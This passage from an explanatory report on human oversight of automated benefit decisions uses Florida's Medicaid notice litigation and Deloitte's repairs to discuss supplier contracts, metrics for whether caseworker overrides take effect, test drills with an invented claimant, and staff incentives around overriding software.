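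The stop took effect 48 days later, on 23 February, after state staff and Deloitte had modified the system. The date comes from the Florida Agency for Health Care Administration and Department of Children and Families' *Defendants’ Notice of Compliance* (2026). Florida normally ended coverage for about 45,000 people a month on income grounds, so a 48-day delay could affect around 70,000. The notice does not include the number of people who lost coverage in the meantime.

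The two agencies described further obstacles in their *Defendants’ Time-Sensitive Motion to Stay Pending Appeal* (2026):

- Deloitte could not start revising the notices until the state had approved the budget.
- The state had no automated way to restore coverage to the 1.2 million people it had already cut off.
- The staff who could build one were the same people who had to write the new notices.
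- The software had not saved the income limits it applied to each person, so the notices could only link to a general table.

C's agency could avoid the second problem by building a tool for reversing many decisions at once before it needs one. The fourth problem is a gap in lineage, which nobody can fill years later.

Delay was also expensive. Florida estimated that continuing coverage would cost $16.5 million in the first month. Since another 45,000 people would stay on Medicaid each month, the total after *n* months would be

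$16.5 million × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2,

or about $346 million after six months. Deloitte's price for revising the notices was $370,900. The estimate assumes that the state was right about everyone's income, and the federal government would have paid most of the bill. Even so, paying for a faster repair would have been cheap by comparison.

In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to accept these costs as a reason to suspend the ruling. The judge pointed out that the state had known about the flaws since at least 2018 and could limit the expense by working faster. She also required the state to report every 30 days the number of hearing requests received and resolved, hearings held, and people whose coverage it had restored while they waited. These counts make it harder to hide a backlog, though they don't show how many people won.

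By May, Florida had sent roughly a million corrective notices, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in November, according to The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026).

Correcting individual cases had not protected some of the families in the case from losing coverage again. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) write in *Case Explainer* that after one child's family sued, the state cut off her coverage again because of the same error. Another family wrongly lost coverage at least four times in about a year. The explainer comes from the organisations that brought the case, but it summarises evidence heard at trial.

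#### Who pays for the repair?

Deloitte told KFF Health News that it is responsible for fixing defects and treats them separately from change requests, which can cost the state extra. The state and Deloitte may disagree about whether a problem is a defect. In Kentucky, Beverly Likens lost her Medicaid coverage in June 2023, partly because a software problem blocked her new application. A lawyer helped her regain coverage quickly, but the state did not fix the problem until ten months later, through a change request that cost $522,455. Kentucky called the problem a limitation of the system, not a technical issue.

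The customer may also struggle to judge the price. In 2023 Deloitte estimated that changing Florida's notices would take 28,000 hours, more than twice the hours the state set aside each year for all revisions. It later offered a narrower version at 12,000 hours, and the estimate after the court's ruling was 2,368 hours. The three jobs differed, so the figures don't prove that Deloitte overcharged. But a Deloitte manager acknowledged in court that extra hours bring the company more revenue, and an agency without its own engineers can't easily tell which version it needs.

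While they wait, staff often work around a fault by hand. Texas had 45 such workarounds in use in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. A workaround can protect C only if every caseworker remembers to apply it.

An error fixed for one customer may also remain in other customers' systems. The National Health Law Program (2024), which represents people on low incomes, complained that Deloitte fixes problems in one state and leaves them in others. Deloitte says the systems are custom-built, so a fault in one may not exist in another. Deloitte could still tell its other customers about each fault so that they can check for it.

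These questions are easiest to settle before signing a contract. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to ask who can pause the system, how quickly, and whether the logs record the reasons for overrides. C's agency should also require a switch it can use without the supplier, a deadline for urgent repairs, and a definition of "defect" that includes wrong results for claimants. Even with these terms, the agency can't pass all the responsibility to the supplier. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that the UK data protection regulator can fine an organisation for failing to supervise a company that processes data for it.

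### Four measures

The EDPS paper calls for standard ways to measure human oversight. The checklist's examples, such as how often operators override decisions and how quickly they react, measure the review. Four other measures would show what happened after the review.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time to effect | Time of the last confirmed correction − time of the override |
| Share of components corrected | Components confirmed as correct ÷ components that held the old decision |
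| Share of losses repaid | Amount paid ÷ total losses established |
| Recurrence rate | Overrides after which the same error returned to the same person within 12 months ÷ all overrides followed for 12 months |

Suppose that 30 days after the override, five of C's six places are correct but the other agency hasn't replied. The agency has paid her 1,350 of the 1,427. The share of components corrected is 5/6, or 83%, and the share of losses repaid is 95%. The time to effect is still unknown but at least 30 days. It is too early to calculate recurrence.

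Each measure can mislead if the agency leaves out the difficult cases. If 80 of 100 overrides take effect in five days and the other 20 are still unfinished after 60, the average for finished overrides is five days. Reporting that 80% took effect within a week and 20% were still open after 60 days is more informative.

The share of components corrected can be high even when many people still have a wrong record somewhere, so the agency should also report the share of overrides that reached every component. When a spot check finds an unlisted component, staff should add it to the total.

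An agency that counts only the losses people claim can improve its repayment score by making claims difficult. It could instead ask a random sample of people it has cleared what they lost because of the decision. Cancelling C's remaining debt of 750 shouldn't count as repayment.

Counting recent overrides can make recurrence look rarer than it is, because the error has not yet had a full year to return. Suppose 400 of the agency's 1,000 overrides are more than a year old, and the error returned within a year in 24 of those 400. The recurrence rate is 6%, but dividing by all 1,000 would give 2.4%. The agency also needs a separate count of other people affected by the same error after the repair. It should search for both kinds of recurrence itself instead of waiting for complaints.

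Outside dispute bodies often can't find out whether platforms carried out their rulings. An organisation checking whether its own overrides took effect has far better access to the evidence.

### Testing an override with a drill

The EDPS checklist recommends planting simulated errors to keep operators alert, provided that this harms nobody. The 2025 paper gives the example of airport scanners that insert images of fictional weapons and tell the operator whether they spotted them. C's agency could use the same idea to test what happens after an override:

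1. Create an invented claimant, T, with a bank account that the agency controls. Warn the other agency and the few staff who need to know.
2. Enter one month's wages twice so that the software flags T, and let the decision spread as usual.
3. Have a caseworker overrule it in the normal way.
4. Time each component's correction and check that T's next payment arrives.
5. Send the duplicate again and see whether the next scoring run stops the payments.
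6. Search every database for T's claim number, including databases missing from the lineage.
7. Remove T everywhere and search again.

T's record needs a label to keep it out of statistics and training data. Apart from the label, the components should process it like any other claim, or the drill will test a route that real claimants never use. In a harder version of the drill, the agency disconnects one component and sees whether the override owner notices. The agency can also time how long the manager takes to suspend the software in a test copy, including at a weekend.

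Drills are best at finding faults that occur every time, such as a fraud list that never receives corrections, but they often miss occasional ones. If a component fails in 2% of overrides, the chance that 12 monthly drills reveal it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, so the agency also has to measure real overrides.

### Do staff have a reason to override?

The EDPS paper describes how managers can discourage overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded employees for processing more debt notices, and many did so without a proper review.

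A target for more overrides would be no better, because caseworkers might then overrule correct decisions. DLA Piper notes that a very low override rate can mean either an excellent system or staff who trust it too much. The agency can find out which applies by having experienced caseworkers check a random sample of decisions without seeing the earlier results.

If the agency sets a target for closed cases, the closure rules could penalise a caseworker for overruling a decision in C's favour. If she upholds the decision, she finishes the case that day, but if she overrules it, the case may stay open for a month. The agency should count her work as finished when she records her finding, and pass the open case to the override owner.

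Managers have a stronger reason to avoid admitting a systematic error. Paying C costs 1,427. If each of the 120 people whose payments stopped because of a duplicated wage lost the same amount, paying them all would cost about 171,000, plus the cost of the search and the repair. A manager who had to pay that from the fraud team's budget might prefer to call C's case a one-off. The agency can reduce the temptation by paying compensation from a central fund and letting the look-back team decide whether to search.

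The checklist says that operators should be able to stop a system without risking reprisals. That protection has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If the agency punishes a manager for a false alarm, the next manager may wait for more complaints before stopping the system, while claimants go without their payments.
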